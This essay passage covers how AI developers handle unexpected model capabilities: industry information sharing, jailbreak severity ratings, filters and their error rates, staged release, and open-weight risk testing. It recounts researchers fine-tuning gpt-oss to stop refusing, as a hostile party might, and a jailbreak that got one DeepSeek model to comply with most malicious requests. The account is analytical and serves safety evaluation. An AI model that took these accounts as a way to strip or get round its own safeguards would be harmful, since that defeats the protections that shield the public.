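Under the industry agreement of March 2025, member companies share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as abilities related to weapons or cyberattacks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The third category is close to what O'Brien and colleagues wanted. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of these kinds. It highlights successes involving vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols, so outsiders can't tell whether members have ever used the agreement to share information about an unexpected capability. The agreement did not yet include companies outside the Forum. A developer may also tell a government agency about a novel capability, voluntarily and perhaps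 informally, according to a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026).

The Forum has since also proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. The rating depends on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A similar scale for newly found abilities would help a coordinator decide which reports to pass on first, but this one starts from an attack on a model's safeguards, and some abilities can be found without one, as when Claude named Kelsey Piper.

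### What a developer can do

Ideally a developer would remove the ability, but this is hard when the ability draws on general knowledge. OpenAI tried this with biology when it trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. It filtered dangerous material out of the training text and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as they would have expected without the cuts.

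So developers mostly leave the ability in place and try to stop people from using it, for example by training the model to refuse. But a reworded request may get through, as with GPT-4V and photos. The model also can't check who is asking, and a journalist testing her own drafts can paste in a paragraph and type the same question as an official hunting a dissident.

A filter is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A developer can add one without retraining the model, and can make it stricter overnight. The main drawback is that filters make mistakes. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, of which 3,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will stop 2,970 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 97% of the conversations it blocks are harmless. A developer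 may accept that error rate to prevent help with biological weapons, but would be less willing to accept it in a filter for requests about holiday photos.

Developers sometimes add safeguards without proof that a model has a dangerous capability. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the office of the report's chair, says that several companies added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

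Withdrawal is the most drastic response. It ends the use of a hosted model at once, but it also breaks every product customers have built on it. It also achieves little if other companies sell models with the same ability. ChatGPT could sometimes identify Piper too, so withdrawing Claude Opus 4.7 would not have made her anonymous.

#### Refusals make measurement harder

When a developer trains a model to refuse, outsiders lose their easiest way of finding out what it can do. Users of Claude Opus 4.8 had this problem when they tried to work out whether it could still name authors.

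OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much further training can change a model's score. One test, Gryphon Free Response, consists of written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the result did not measure its knowledge. After Wallace and colleagues trained it not to refuse and gave it more training in biology and web searches, it scored higher than the experts.

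A refusal is still useful, since it stops casual users and slows down others. But it can reassure people too much. If a later jailbreak restores the ability, the public will have no recent measurement of how strong that ability is. A developer can avoid this by giving trusted testers a version that doesn't refuse and letting them publish at least an outline of what they find, so that others don't have to rely on the developer's own claims.

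### Releasing in stages

A developer that expects a model to show unexpected capabilities can give a small group access before releasing it more widely. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this, in different ways, with models that were good at hacking.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* recounts. In September, OpenAI began a wider release of GPT-6 Astra but kept the model's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

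A developer that holds back the whole model also holds back the abilities that nobody has found yet. If it releases the model and blocks only hacking, any other ability that its tests missed reaches everyone on the first day. A drawback of Anthropic's approach is that a small group of users also discovers less. Companies that want to secure their software will test the model on software, and are unlikely to test whether it can identify who wrote an anonymous pamphlet.

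In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues described a hypothetical case much like that of Mythos Preview. A developer finds during training that its model has become far better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the government coordinator and tightens its own security, and agencies use the model to find and repair weak points. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has little effect. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners carried out the repair part of this scenario.

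The imagined year was optimistic. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April success rate on one of AISI's simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 didn't belong to a hostile state, but the result suggests that one developer's restraint may give defenders months at best. They also have to install the repairs in that time, which many organisations are slow to do.

Governments can also be part of an early stage. In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers to let the US government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI submitted Astra. The testing framework is confidential, CBS News reports, and neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. If the reviewers find an unexpected ability, the people who could defend against it may never hear about it.

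### Open weights

None of these responses works once people have downloaded a model. The developer can't add a filter to copies on other people's computers, and anyone with some skill can train the refusals away. So before publishing weights, a developer has to consider what the model could do after a hostile expert has modified it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testing should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

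Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace and colleagues trained it further, as a hostile expert might. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computation who could not train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals almost to zero without damaging its general ability. To improve its biology skills, they then trained it to search the web and to find errors they had planted in laboratory instructions, among other tasks. To improve its hacking skills, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

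The baseline was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" danger level in both fields. The modified model beat o3 by a point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory protocols. On four more tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3.

The hacking results barely changed. The original model had not been refusing those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from problems such as wasting time and misusing tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They point out that an attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

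OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results. The test was far better than counting refusals and gave a reasonable answer to the question it was designed for, but it had gaps, most of which Wallace and colleagues list themselves. They used simple scaffolds and rather little training data, and did not try putting the filtered biology text back. They also left out self-improvement, the third danger on OpenAI's list, because they thought the model was far below the threshold.

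Another part of the argument was that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, some other open model scored at or near its level. This argument is fair for a single release, but every developer can make it in turn. If each new open model is slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even though no single one looked like a large step. Wallace and colleagues also warn about this and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

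The test has a more basic limit for unanticipated capabilities because it covered only two fields, both of which people were already worried about. It also measured only what OpenAI could elicit in mid-2025. Anyone who later invents a new technique like step-by-step prompting will be able to apply it to the same weights, and OpenAI won't be able to respond.

Open weights make capabilities easier to discover because researchers can remove the refusals themselves, run as many tests as they can pay for, and return to exactly the same model years later. Governments also test open models after release. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including one that had been available since May. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American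 models tested. Such results can help companies choose other models and help defenders know what to expect, but no one can recall the weights once they are released.

### The dispute over learning from use

OpenAI has long argued that developers should release models gradually because they can learn some things only from real use. The evidence on coverage supports this, since neither test suites nor replayed conversations can include uses that nobody has thought of yet. Longpre and his co-authors, who don't usually defend the industry, also think that many flaws appear only once a model is in wide use. If developers release small improvements often, each surprise should also be smaller than if they kept their models secret for five years and then released them, and people have time to adjust before the next one.

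Critics answer that the public bears the risk of this experiment while the developer gets most of the benefit. The people at risk often aren't customers and never agreed to any terms of service. They include people whose address a model can work out from a balcony photo, or whose anonymous reviews it can now attribute to them. In a medical trial, participants consent, somebody records the results, and the organisers can stop if patients get hurt. But when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, no outsider was responsible for recording that it could unmask people.

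OpenAI's side can reasonably reply that if a model is held back, people may only meet the same ability later, in a rival's product with weaker safeguards. This supports releasing a model to a few people first and watching for surprises, but it doesn't justify general release as soon as the standard tests are finished. The argument is also much weaker when one misuse could kill many people, because developers might learn of the danger only after a disaster. OpenAI seems to accept this in practice, since it restricted Astra's cyber functions.

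Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a premise that both sides share, that testing a model can settle whether it is safe. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) argues that it can't, because harm depends on context that the model doesn't have. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. The text may be identical to an honest company's email, and only the link makes it dangerous. A model that refused to write such emails would be useless to honest companies, so it makes more sense to rely on email filters and browser warnings, which can check the link.

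The ability to identify who wrote a text fits this argument well. The same answer could help a historian attribute an old pamphlet or help the police arrest whoever wrote a new one, and evaluators cannot distinguish the two uses by testing the model.

Relying on defences outside the model works only where such defences exist. Email filters were already good before language models arrived. A writer whose old posts a model has already learned from has no equivalent protection, and rewriting new posts in another style only partly works. For pathogens, there are outside defences such as screening DNA orders, but a single failure could be catastrophic, so it would be reckless to rely on them alone. Narayanan and Kapoor do see model testing as useful for early warning of what attackers will be able to do. The warning helps only if it reaches the people who run the defences in time for them to act.
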